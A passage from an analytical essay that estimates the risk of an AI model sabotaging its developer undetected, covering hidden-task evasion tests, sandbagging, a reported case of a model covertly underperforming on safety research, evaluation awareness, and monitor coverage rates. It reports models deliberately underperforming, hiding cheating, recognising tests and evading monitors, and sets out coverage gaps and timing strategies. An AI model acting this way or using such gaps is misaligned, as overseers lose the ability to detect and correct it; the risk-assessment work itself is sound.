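| Mythos 5 | June | Near 0%, or 9.2% with an optimised prompt | 14.4% | Same set-up as for Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 16–17% | About 25% | New monitor, best of several prompts |

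"Reasoning" here is the text a model writes for itself before acting. Each figure in the rows for Mythos 5 and 5.1 is an average over 24 tasks.

The scores in the third column depend on how each test was run, so they don't show that the ability fell sharply in the spring and returned in September. Opus 4.6 scored 18% in February, but when Anthropic retested it for the June report with long, visible reasoning, it scored close to zero. Mythos Preview scored about 3.8% in April, but when Anthropic retested it in September with the new monitor and the best available prompt, it matched the 16–17% of Mythos 5.1. The models had not changed between reports, so these differences come from the test.

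Results are only reliably comparable within a single report. In the June report, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well when the monitor couldn't see their reasoning. In the September report, Mythos 5.1 did as well as Mythos Preview when the monitor could see their reasoning and slightly worse when it couldn't. This test therefore shows little sign of improvement between April and September.

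Other tests give a different ranking. Anthropic also uses LinuxArena, in which the model works on a real Linux machine. Mythos 5.1 had the highest rates there of any model Anthropic had released, at 13% with extended reasoning and 22% without. The UK AI Security Institute ran a third test on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's summary, the institute found the model better than Mythos Preview at completing side tasks undetected, although it had scored level or behind in Anthropic's own tests. Against a weak monitor that saw only the model's actions, Mythos 5 completed more than 60% of the side tasks, and the monitor was not much better than guessing at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. A stronger monitor did much better. The ability to evade therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, so the company would need to run the test with its own filter.

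### Reasons the scores may be too low

The June results for Mythos 5 show how much a score can depend on elicitation. With the standard prompt, the monitor caught the model on essentially every attempt. Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run, so refusals don't explain the low score. An automated search for a better prompt raised the model's success rate to 9.2%, and Anthropic concluded that the near-zero score understated what the model could do. An assessor who had seen only the first score might have set q much too low.

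The set-up may also make the task harder than real evasion. The instructions for the side task are in the prompt, and Anthropic thinks this may make a model more likely to give itself away than if it had a hidden goal of its own. Both problems lower d in Bayes' rule.

The model may also have sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos Preview that it had trained to comply with harmful requests, and this version did slightly worse than the original. That makes it less likely that an ordinary reluctance to do harm was holding down the original's score. Anthropic acknowledges that this result doesn't rule out other motives, because the company had not trained the model on the task and the model could probably detect that it was in a test.

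Training on correct answers, the method that worked best for Taylor and colleagues, is awkward here because a correct answer to a hidden-task test is a run in which the model evades the monitor. Training on such runs may teach the model a skill it didn't have, and Anthropic expects that training directly against a monitor that reads the reasoning would produce unrealistically high scores. Anthropic instead trained Mythos 5 on successful runs from one test and measured the effect on another. Its score rose, but by less than with the optimised prompt. This resembles the training on *other* tests that failed to remove sandbagging in the auditing game, so the modest gain isn't very reassuring.

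Anthropic nevertheless considers sandbagging unlikely in Mythos Preview. Scores on hidden-task tests have followed a plausible upward trend from one model generation to the next, and the company doubts that a model could aim for a score that fits the trend, especially without showing signs of this in its reasoning. This argument is somewhat persuasive within a single report but weaker across reports, because changes in the tests have moved the scores by more than the differences between models. Anthropic also found one run, in a test of AI research skills, where Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious.

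For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a grader model look for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from tests of biological and cyber capabilities. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10. But reading transcripts worked badly in the auditing game, so a clean result here should raise d a little at most.

### OpenAI's finding of covert underperformance

A low score can also mislead when the model has no plan to hide anything. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did less work on safety research than on comparable tasks and didn't tell the user. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, researchers took the same code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on AI capabilities. They graded the work against a checklist that the model couldn't see. Astra completed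 about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Open refusals account for little of the gap. When OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also left out every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results, the gap had grown from almost nothing.

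*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that in most of the sessions where staff first noticed the underperformance, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour. Telling the model to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to conceal its abilities or influence decisions about its release. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about work that seemed risky, although IT之家 notes that OpenAI couldn't exclude motives that never appeared in the reasoning. The motive makes little difference to d. A test of whether a model can evade a filter resembles safety research, and a model that puts less effort into such work will seem less able than it is. If the effect reduced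 the company's detection rate in the same proportion, d would fall from 80% to 50%, and a clean test would lower q from 30% to only about 18%. Nobody has measured whether it does.

It could also affect tests that the model helps with. One OpenAI researcher using Astra to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until they switched to a different model. A company that uses its newest model as an automated red-teamer could mistake a similar lack of progress for evidence that its filter is strong.

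The finding concerns one model and one type of work, and both scores were low. But it shows that looking for refusals and reading the reasoning, the usual safeguards against a misleading score, can miss most of the problem.

### Models that recognise tests

Sandbagging in the strict sense requires a model to at least suspect that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it seems to be increasing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found the same trend that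 month, with GPT-6.2 Astra showing more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

These counts rely mainly on what models write, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic has a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text descriptions. In one case, Anthropic applied it to an early version of Mythos 5.1 in a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

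Evaluation awareness most undermines tests of what a model *chooses* to do, because a model that behaves well only when watched will pass them. OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that evaluation awareness might be distorting such results. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, decided that its tests of the model were of limited use for this reason.

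The effect is less clear for tests of ability. In a hidden-task test, the developer tells the model to evade a monitor, so the model very likely suspects a test. This lowers d only if it leads the model to hold back, so the assessors need to estimate the probability that it does, which was 50% in the company's example. Making the test more realistic could help, but only with models that it fools.

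Anthropic has repeated its behavioural tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. In Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. A large increase in deception would have been strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of a large change is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because Anthropic hasn't shown with a positive control that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

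eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model sometimes escaped detection in adversarial tests by deliberately underperforming or by carrying out particular sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. This limits what the results show about Astra's inclinations, but q concerns ability, so instructed successes count fully as evidence.

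### Degrees of ability

A model that succeeds in 15% of runs on a hidden-task test plainly has some ability, so the result doesn't mean that q is 15%. It is more useful to ask how much ability the model has.

The assessors can answer it by spreading their prior over the three levels of ability from the earlier example, this time with less confidence that the model can't evade. They give the model 20 independent hidden tasks, using their own filter, and it gets three past. For each level, they multiply the prior by the probability of three successes in 20, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

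| Level | Miss rate | Prior | After 3 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't evade | 2% | 70% | 24% |
| Can on some tasks | 30% | 20% | 76% |
| Almost always can | 95% | 10% | Almost 0% |

The average miss rate is now about 23%. (It is above the measured 15% because the assessors allowed for only three levels. A finer scale would bring it closer.)

The test seems to have ruled out the highest level, but this holds only if the model tried. Suppose a model at the highest level has a 50% chance of sandbagging by performing like a model at the middle level. The highest level then still has a probability of 16%, and the average miss rate rises to about 35%. A model with a middling score can therefore be more capable than its score indicates, and a yes-or-no treatment of evasion would miss this.

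Averages over tasks also don't show how successes are distributed. Anthropic notes that the successes of Mythos 5 were concentrated in a few tasks, as with earlier models. A model that knew which tasks those were could attempt only them, just as a model might keep to a filter's weak type. Anthropic tested for this by telling Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only when confident of success. With the most effective prompt, the model attempted only one SHADE-Arena task, and succeeded undetected in about 35% of its attempts at it. On the second test, the same prompt lowered its success rate per attempt. Anthropic reads this as some evidence that the model couldn't reliably pick its opportunities, though the evidence is limited because one side of the comparison rests on a single task.

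In the mixture formula, the assessors could set m1 to the average score if the model attempts whatever comes up, and to a higher value if it chooses its attempts well.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Any value of q applies to one version of one model, and the versions change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Even a test completed just before a release may have used a slightly different model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR tested an early version of the model, which was better at AI research than the released one, and that Anthropic already had a newer model in internal use.

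Some abilities that matter for evasion have changed very fast. OpenAI measures how often a model can follow instructions to alter its written reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning are less reliable when a model can do so. For reasoning of medium length, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. An assessor who extrapolated from the first two models would probably have expected an increase, but perhaps not one this large. The November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitors in some tests.

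The company can allow for this by raising q with each new version it hasn't yet tested. After the clean test with a detection rate of 80%, q was 7.9%. If its assessors think that each new version has a 10% chance of gaining the ability when the last one lacked it, then

q = 0.079 + 0.921 × 0.10 ≈ 0.171

After one untested version, q is 17.1%, and after two it is 25.4%, close to the 30% the company started with. The 10% is a guess, and it should be higher if the new version is much stronger in general.

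A model's ability to evade its filter can also change while its weights stay the same. Better prompts changed it for Mythos 5, and more time to reason, new tools or published details about a filter might too. The company should therefore also repeat the test when it changes the filter or what the model can use or see.

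## Conservative figures when the probabilities are themselves uncertain

The company has been using single numbers for m0 and q, but its assessors may not be willing to vouch for them. An assessor might say only, "I am 95% confident that the filter's miss rate is at most 1%." The rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and the remaining 5% of the assessor's probability has no such limit. The risk estimate still needs a miss probability, and a cautious assessor can use the highest value consistent with the statement.

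### What 5% of doubt costs

To find that figure, the assessor puts each share of the probability at the worst point it could occupy. The 95% goes at a miss rate of exactly 1%, and the 5% goes at 100%, where the filter misses everything:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the general rule in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor claims that the rate is at most y, and gives probability x to the claim being false, the expected rate could be as high as x + y − xy. This is the mixture formula with m0 = y, q = x and m1 = 1.

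Nearly all of the 5.95% comes from the assessor's 5% doubt. If the assessor had been 95% confident of a rate of at most 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower, the result would still have been 5.01%.

The rule grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B. The original target for the reactor's primary protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that if experts were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could cautiously treat one in 1,000 as true. Their rule requires far more than fair confidence for this, namely 99.91% confidence in the one in 10,000 figure.

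### Updating the worst case

Successful tests can bring the figure down quickly. The method for calculating by how much is *conservative Bayesian inference*, and it has four steps.

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1%.
2. The analyst considers every prior distribution over the miss rate that fits those beliefs. There are infinitely many.
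3. The analyst updates each of them on the test results, using Bayes' rule.
4. The analyst reports the worst answer that any of them gives.

Nobody has to go through infinitely many priors one by one. Bishop and colleagues prove that after n tests without a miss, the worst prior has only two points: a probability of 1 − x at the rate y, and a probability of x at some higher rate z. The expected miss rate is then

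[(1 − x) × y × (1 − y)ⁿ + x × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x) × (1 − y)ⁿ + x × (1 − z)ⁿ]

and the analyst chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. The terms (1 − y)ⁿ and (1 − z)ⁿ are the chances of passing all n tests at each rate. Before any tests, the worst z is 100%. One caught output rules that out, and z keeps falling after that, because a very leaky filter would probably have missed something by now.

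If the assessor can claim some probability θ that the rate is exactly zero, there is a simpler formula. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use it for catastrophic failures of an underwater robot. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is at most

(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(n + 1) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

Here are both results for an assessor with 5% of doubt:

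| Tests without a miss | Worst z for the 1% claim | Expected miss rate, 95% sure it is at most 1% | Expected miss rate, 95% sure it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 1 | 51% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.18% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.02% | 0.019% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.00% | 0.0019% |

The third column never drops below 1%, however many tests the filter passes, because the assessor didn't say how far below 1% the rate might be. The last column has no such floor. Bishop and colleagues expect real experts to be more comfortable claiming that a very simple system may be perfect than claiming that a complex one has a tiny failure rate. The company can't claim that a neural-network filter may be perfect, so it has to use the third column.

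### When the tests include misses

The formula above covers only filters with no misses in testing, and the company's filter missed 10 of its 500 test examples. Once there are misses, the single statement "95% confident of at most 1%" is useless. It allows the whole 95% probability to be assigned to a miss rate of exactly zero, which one miss disproves. That leaves only the other 5%, which could be assigned to a miss rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

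*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general problem, for any number of observed failures, any number of future demands and beliefs about any number of ranges. It shows that once a failure has occurred, a useful answer requires at least three ranges. Suppose the company's assessors give a 5% chance that the miss rate is below 1%, a 90% chance that it is between 1% and 4%, and a 5% chance that it is higher. After 10 misses in 500, the worst expected miss rate is 4.0%. The data make rates well above 4% very unlikely, but the method still assumes a rate at the top of the middle range.

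This caution greatly increases the number of tests required. Salako and Muhammad compare the conservative method with ordinary Bayesian inference from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. To support a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly, ordinary inference requires 4,602 tests without a failure. The conservative method, using three ranges that agree with the same uniform prior, requires 46,861. If one test fails, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

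They also stress that the method is conservative only for the question the analyst asked. The 5.95% figure applies to a single attempt. For sabotage that needs three misses in a row, the worst case is about 5%, not the 0.02% that comes from cubing 5.95%.

### Tests that don't resemble use

All these results assume that the test examples are a fair sample of what the filter will face, and that whoever scores the tests recognises every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how the bound changes when the mix of demands changes. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the probability of failure per demand. Only six of the tests came from one class, which the testers expected to make up 0.2% of real demands.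 If that class actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to about 4%.

Their remedy requires little extra testing. Another 300 tests of the third class would limit the bound to about 0.22%, and another 300 tests of every class would keep it at 0.1% for any shift of up to ten percentage points.

A model that evades a filter changes the mix of attempts much more than that. If every attempt came from the third class, the only relevant evidence would be that class's six clean tests, and the bound would be 39%. Extra tests help only for classes the testers have thought of. If the model finds a class with no tests, the bound is 100%.

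The effect of 100 caught examples depends on what the assessor's 5% doubt is about. If the doubt is that the filter might be worse at ordinary detection than it looks, the examples reduce the figure from 5.95% to 1.02%. If the doubt is that the model can evade the filter, the examples are irrelevant and the figure stays at 5.95%. An assessor who uses a single overall miss rate, without separating m0 from q, will wrongly count the caught examples as evidence against evasion.

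A long clean test record can even lower conservative confidence in the filter. Salako and Zhao show that if the assessor allows any chance that test results are positively correlated, conservative confidence in the software first rises with the number of clean tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. One explanation they give is that the tests may be "unrepresentatively" easy.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. An assessor is 95% sure that the tests are sound and the filter's miss rate is 0.5%, and sees a 5% chance that the tests are so easy any filter would pass them. After 100 tests without a miss, the probability that the tests are too easy rises to 8%. It reaches 39% after 500 tests and 89% after 1,000, because a filter with a 0.5% miss rate would probably have missed something by then. A company whose filter catches every one of thousands of red-team attempts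 should therefore check whether the attempts were hard enough to test the filter.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The miss rate is only one factor in the estimate. The others are uncertain too, and the company has to combine them somehow. Suppose its assessors now give each factor a median and a 95% upper bound three times as high:

| | Median | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attempt | 1% | 3% |
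| Probability of a miss | 6% | 18% |
| Probability of harm given a miss | 20% | 60% |

(The probability of harm is lower than the 50% used so far, to leave room for the bound.)

Multiplying the medians is the quickest approach and gives a risk of 1 in 8,300 a year. This is a typical value, but it understates the expected risk because each factor could be further above its median than below it.

Multiplying the three upper bounds gives 1 in 310. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, and the three 5% doubts add up to 15%, as the doubts about the two reactor channels did. Without further assumptions, the company can therefore claim only 85% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 310. To guarantee 95% confidence, it would need bounds that each hold with about 98.3% confidence.

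Yet 1 in 310 may also be far too pessimistic, because it supposes that all three factors are near their limits at once. Simulation avoids this. The analyst gives every factor a distribution, has a computer draw one value from each, multiplies them and repeats the process thousands of times. If the three factors are independent and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the results are approximately:

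| Way of combining | Annual probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Product of the medians | 1 in 8,300 |
| Mean of the simulated risk | 1 in 4,300 |
| 95th percentile of the simulated risk | 1 in 1,200 |
| Product of the upper bounds | 1 in 310 |

The simulated risk exceeds 1 in 310 only about 0.2% of the time. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude, because a few extreme cases pull the mean up. Here the risk is below the mean in about 72% of draws. But an estimate of expected harm should include the extreme cases. A company has to decide separately which of these figures it should compare with its limit.

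The simulation's precision depends on assuming independence. If all three bounds could fail in the same 5% of cases, by an unknown amount, the expected risk could be as high as 5.3%. There would be a milder form of dependence if a model that can evade the filter is also more likely to try.

Intervals require fewer assumptions than simulation. The assessor gives a lower and an upper value for each input, without claiming to know which values in between are more likely. If m0 is between 1% and 3.4%, q between 1% and 20%, and m1 between 50% and 100%, the miss probability is between 1.5% and 23%. Like the product of upper bounds, the top of this range assumes that every input takes its worst value at once. With more inputs, the range soon becomes too wide to be of much use.

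Intervals can, however, show the assessor that test results conflict with prior beliefs. For the robot's less serious failures, Zhao and colleagues use a version in which the assessor treats prior knowledge as a number of imaginary tests. Suppose the company expects an m0 between 1% and 3%, and counts this belief as equivalent to between 100 and 300 tests. It then runs 100 real tests. If the filter misses two, the interval narrows to 1.25–2.75%. If it misses ten, the interval moves up and widens, to 3.25–6.5%, because the observed miss rate is well above the range the company expected. An analyst using a single prior would get one number each time, with no change in width to show the conflict.

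### Where a distribution for q comes from

The company can base a distribution for m0 on test results, but it has much less evidence for q and m1. Evidence that a model lacks an ability is often weak even when it is collected carefully. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites a review of a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to cause harm in deployment. The reviewers found that the proxy tests behind the argument only weakly confirmed it.

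One way to estimate q is from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. If two of the company's last eight model versions could evade the filter when tested, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 30% for the next version, with a 90% range from 10% to 55%. But later versions tend to be more capable, so the company might count only the last three. If both versions that could evade the filter are among those three, the estimate rises to 60%. The data don't determine which reference class is right.

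The alternative is to ask experts in a structured way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for this and applies it mainly to cyberattacks that people carry out with AI help. The experts first estimate each quantity independently, then discuss and revise their answers, and the analysts combine the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

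Murray and colleagues tie the questions to test results. They ask experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably do, and to estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group using that model could write a certain kind of malware. The company could similarly ask how likely a model is to get past the company's filter if it gets past a test monitor in 15% of runs.

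The analysts then fit a distribution to each answer and run a simulation. In each run they take all the values from one expert, so an expert's general pessimism affects every input. This preserves some of the correlations between inputs that the independent simulation above left out.

The procedure can take up to a month of part-time work per risk model, from people who know both AI and the field in question, and there are few such people. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups, but on one risk model they were much more pessimistic than the human experts. To check human review, the team secretly altered three of twelve estimates before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field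 with plenty of past incidents to compare against, and there are hardly any past incidents of deliberate evasion by a model.

Some of the limitations that Murray and colleagues list matter a great deal for filters. They don't model how the number of people who attempt an attack depends on its chance of success (the link between q and a1), although they expect better odds to attract more attackers. They also take capability tests at face value. If models were sandbagging, or testers hadn't drawn out their full ability, every scenario would understate the risk at once, and Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this to "dominate any other parameter".

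The miss probability for a single attempt is linear in q, so it depends only on the average of q. A range from 10% to 55% with a mean of 30% gives the same answer as 30% exactly, though the range still shows the company how far new evidence might move the estimate. The spread of m1 matters when a harm takes several misses. If it takes three, for example, cubing the average of m1 gives too low a figure.

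More capable models may also make the estimates less certain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study, applies the method to nine attack scenarios. In almost all of them, the distribution of total risk widened as the assumed AI capability increased. No single factor explained the uncertainty, so better data on any one factor would not have removed it.

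### Numbers or words

Some critics think assessors shouldn't produce figures like these at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to "pseudo-quantification", which makes speculation look like measurement. They are writing about forecasts of human extinction, but a similar objection applies to a q based on a handful of expert guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources.

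*Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes events that we can list but can't assign probabilities to from events that nobody has yet imagined, and it argues that advanced AI involves both. A filter's assessors can name evasion as a possibility but can't list every way it might happen, and a distribution for m1 covers only what the experts had in mind when they gave their answers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) responds to the lack of evidence by recommending ways to express uncertainty other than a probability. The intervals above are a modest step towards this.

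The usual alternative to a number is a word, but words have the same problem and it is harder to see. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reader can't tell from those words whether the risk had doubled or increased fiftyfold. Two of the invented company's assessors could both write "low" when one means 1 in 200 a year and the other means 1 in 10,000, and they might never discover that they disagree. Anyone who decides that a "low" risk is acceptable has also judged how large it is, whether or not they write that judgement down.

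Murray and colleagues add that a vague prediction is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, a reviewer can find the faulty input, but there is much less to check if the forecast says only that damage will rise "significantly". *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, likewise argues that probabilities let people track whose predictions are accurate.

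This defence is stronger for m0 than for q, because the company can check m0 against new test data within days. It can check q only across many models, and only after better tests show what those models could do all along. If the assessors put q at 5% for each of 20 models, and five turn out to have been able to evade the filter, the estimates were almost certainly too low. If they were right and the cases were independent, a result like this would occur only about 0.3% of the time. A record of 20 "low" ratings could not be tested this way. Until the company has checked its numerical estimates of q against such results, a figure like 6.4% is more precise than the evidence supports, and the company would do better to publish the range and note which inputs it measured and which came from judgement.

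## What coverage gaps and a clean deployment record imply

The invented company has used its model for six months, and its monitor hasn't caught a single attempt at sabotage. This is a weaker reason to lower q than it may seem, because a model that can evade the monitor would also go uncaught. The record is much better evidence against a model that attempts sabotage and can't hide it.

### Three explanations for a clean record

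Suppose the assessors started with a 90% probability that the model never attempts sabotage, a 7% probability that it attempts sabotage but can't evade the monitor, and a 3% probability that it attempts sabotage and can evade. If the model does make attempts, they assume it has made 20 so far. The monitor inspects a random half of the model's activity. Of the attempts it inspects, it catches 80% if the model is unable to evade and 5% if the model is able to. (All these numbers are illustrative. The 20% miss rate for an unable model is higher than the company's usual 2% because a catch here also requires a person to read the flag and recognise the problem.)

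For an unable model, the chance of a catch is 0.5 × 0.80 = 40% per attempt, so all 20 attempts go unnoticed with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. For an able model, the chance of a catch is 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% per attempt, and all 20 go unnoticed with probability 0.975²⁰, or 60%. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a clean record | After the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
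| Never attempts | 90% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Attempts, can't evade | 7% | 0.004% | 0.0003% |
| Attempts, can evade | 3% | 60% | 2.0% |

The record practically eliminates the unable model, but the probability of an able one falls only from 3% to 2%.

The six-month record is still good news for the company, because it lowers the probability that the model is attempting sabotage and that its next attempt would go unnoticed from 7.1% to 1.9%. But most of the original 7.1% came from the possibility that the model was unable to evade the filter, and almost all of the remaining 1.9% comes from evasion. If the company uses the record to lower its estimate of how often the model attempts sabotage, it should also stop applying an average miss rate to the remaining attempts, because m1, the miss rate under evasion, now applies to nearly all of them.

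How much a clean record lowers these probabilities depends on the number of attempts it covers, not the number of months. If the model would have made only two attempts in the six months, the probability of an able model is still 3.0%, and the probability of an unable one is 2.6%. The company would need a clean record covering 48 attempts to bring the probability of an able model below 1%, and 139 attempts to bring it below 0.1%. The company can't get the number of attempts from its logs, because nobody knows how many a misaligned model would have made.

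The 2.0% also depends on how the able model's attempts relate to one another and to the gaps in coverage:

| Assumption about the monitor or the able model | Probability of an able model after the clean record |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.0% |
| The monitor inspects all activity | 1.2% |
| The model's method of evasion always works (95% likely) or never does (5%) | 3.1% |
| The model acts only where nobody inspects | 3.2% |

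The probability rises in the last two rows. The clean record rules out the unable model but is little or no evidence against the able one, so the able model's share of the remaining probability grows slightly.

### The argument from gradual warning

Developers can reasonably reply to this calculation that the company's evidence includes its whole history with weaker models, as well as six months with this one. If the ability to evade grows gradually from one version to the next, and the current model is inclined to sabotage, then earlier versions with similar training probably had the same inclination but less ability. Some of their attempts would have failed, and somebody would have noticed.

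Recent test results give this argument some support. In the hidden-task tests, Anthropic's models got past the monitor in about a quarter of runs at most, so a model at that level would usually get caught if it made repeated attempts on inspected activity. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic similarly argues that a model would have to think about sabotage a great deal to succeed even once, and that monitors would catch it at least once along the way. People have also noticed models misbehaving. The podcast host Wiblin describes several that cheated on hard tasks and tried to hide it from users, and Anthropic saw rare cases of active obfuscation in early versions of Mythos Preview. These look like the crude early attempts that the argument predicts, although the models were trying to finish a task, not sabotage their developer.

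The more likely a warning was, the more the argument should reassure the company. Suppose the assessors think that, if the current model is an able saboteur, there is an 80% chance that an earlier version would have attempted sabotage and been caught. Since none was caught, the probability that the current model is an able saboteur drops from 2.0% to 0.4%. If the chance of a warning was only 50%, it drops to 1.0%. The company can count this evidence only once, so it can't apply this reduction if the assessors already took the earlier models' clean records into account when they chose the prior of 3%.

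### A sudden jump or a model that waits

A sudden jump in capability would skip the stage of failed attempts. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". thezvi judges that the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases. A developer may not see the next such step coming. Axios quotes the report as saying, about an unreleased internal model, that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register increases in capability.

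A jump in general capability can come without a similar jump in evasion. In Anthropic's June results, the evasion score rose only from near zero for Opus 4.6 to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, though these scores depend heavily on the prompt. But the ability of OpenAI's models to control their written reasoning rose from 16% to 61% between two releases. The company could reasonably put the chance of a jump at 10% or at 40%, and the evidence wouldn't show which estimate is better.

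A model that waits is a harder problem for the gradual-warning argument because it produces no failed attempts. As thezvi points out, a model that understands the consequences of getting caught may not act until well after it is able to succeed. Once models can foresee failure, several generations could do nothing before one is strong enough to avoid it.

The company includes a waiting model in the 90% probability it gives to models that have made no attempts. Suppose the assessors had assigned 2 of those 90 percentage points to a waiting model. The clean record would raise the probability of a waiting model to 2.2%, slightly more than the probability of a model that has been evading the monitor all along. Further clean months could not lower the probability of a waiting model.

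There is some evidence that current models aren't patient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary diagnosis of several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during security tests. It lists recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, as one cause, and this is nearly the opposite of waiting for a safe moment. A model that waits may also lose its chance to act when developers replace their models every few months. thezvi observes that people often act when they are about to lose the option to wait. If that applies to models, the last weeks before a model's retirement could be riskier than its clean record suggests.

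### How much activity the monitors inspect

The gradual-warning argument also assumes that someone inspects the activity where the failed attempts would occur. Whether this is true depends on coverage, c, not on how good the monitor is or how capable the model is.

The August report gives unusually specific figures for Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of its models. Two language models act as monitors. One reads only the guarded model's output, while the other also reads the prompt. The share they inspect varies by "surface", meaning the route by which people and programs use a model. The last column below, which is calculated rather than taken from the report, shows for each surface the chance that a *perfect* monitor would see at least one of 20 attempts if all of them occurred there and the sampling were random.

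| Surface | Monitor reads | Share inspected | Chance of seeing at least one of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in the most common agent software | Output | 100% | 100% |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 64% |
| Potentially impactful actions in common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 3.9% |
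| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.4% |

These shares apply to most but not all internal users, and the monitor that reads the prompt also receives everything the other monitor flags. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, adds that roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the more thorough monitor at some point. But flags must pass a second stage before researchers see them, and the researchers review only about 50 cases a week by hand. In Anthropic's evaluations, thezvi reports, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 and in two cases lost most of the true positives. If the second stage loses half of the true positives, an attempt has at most a 12.5% chance of reaching a person when the monitor samples 25%.

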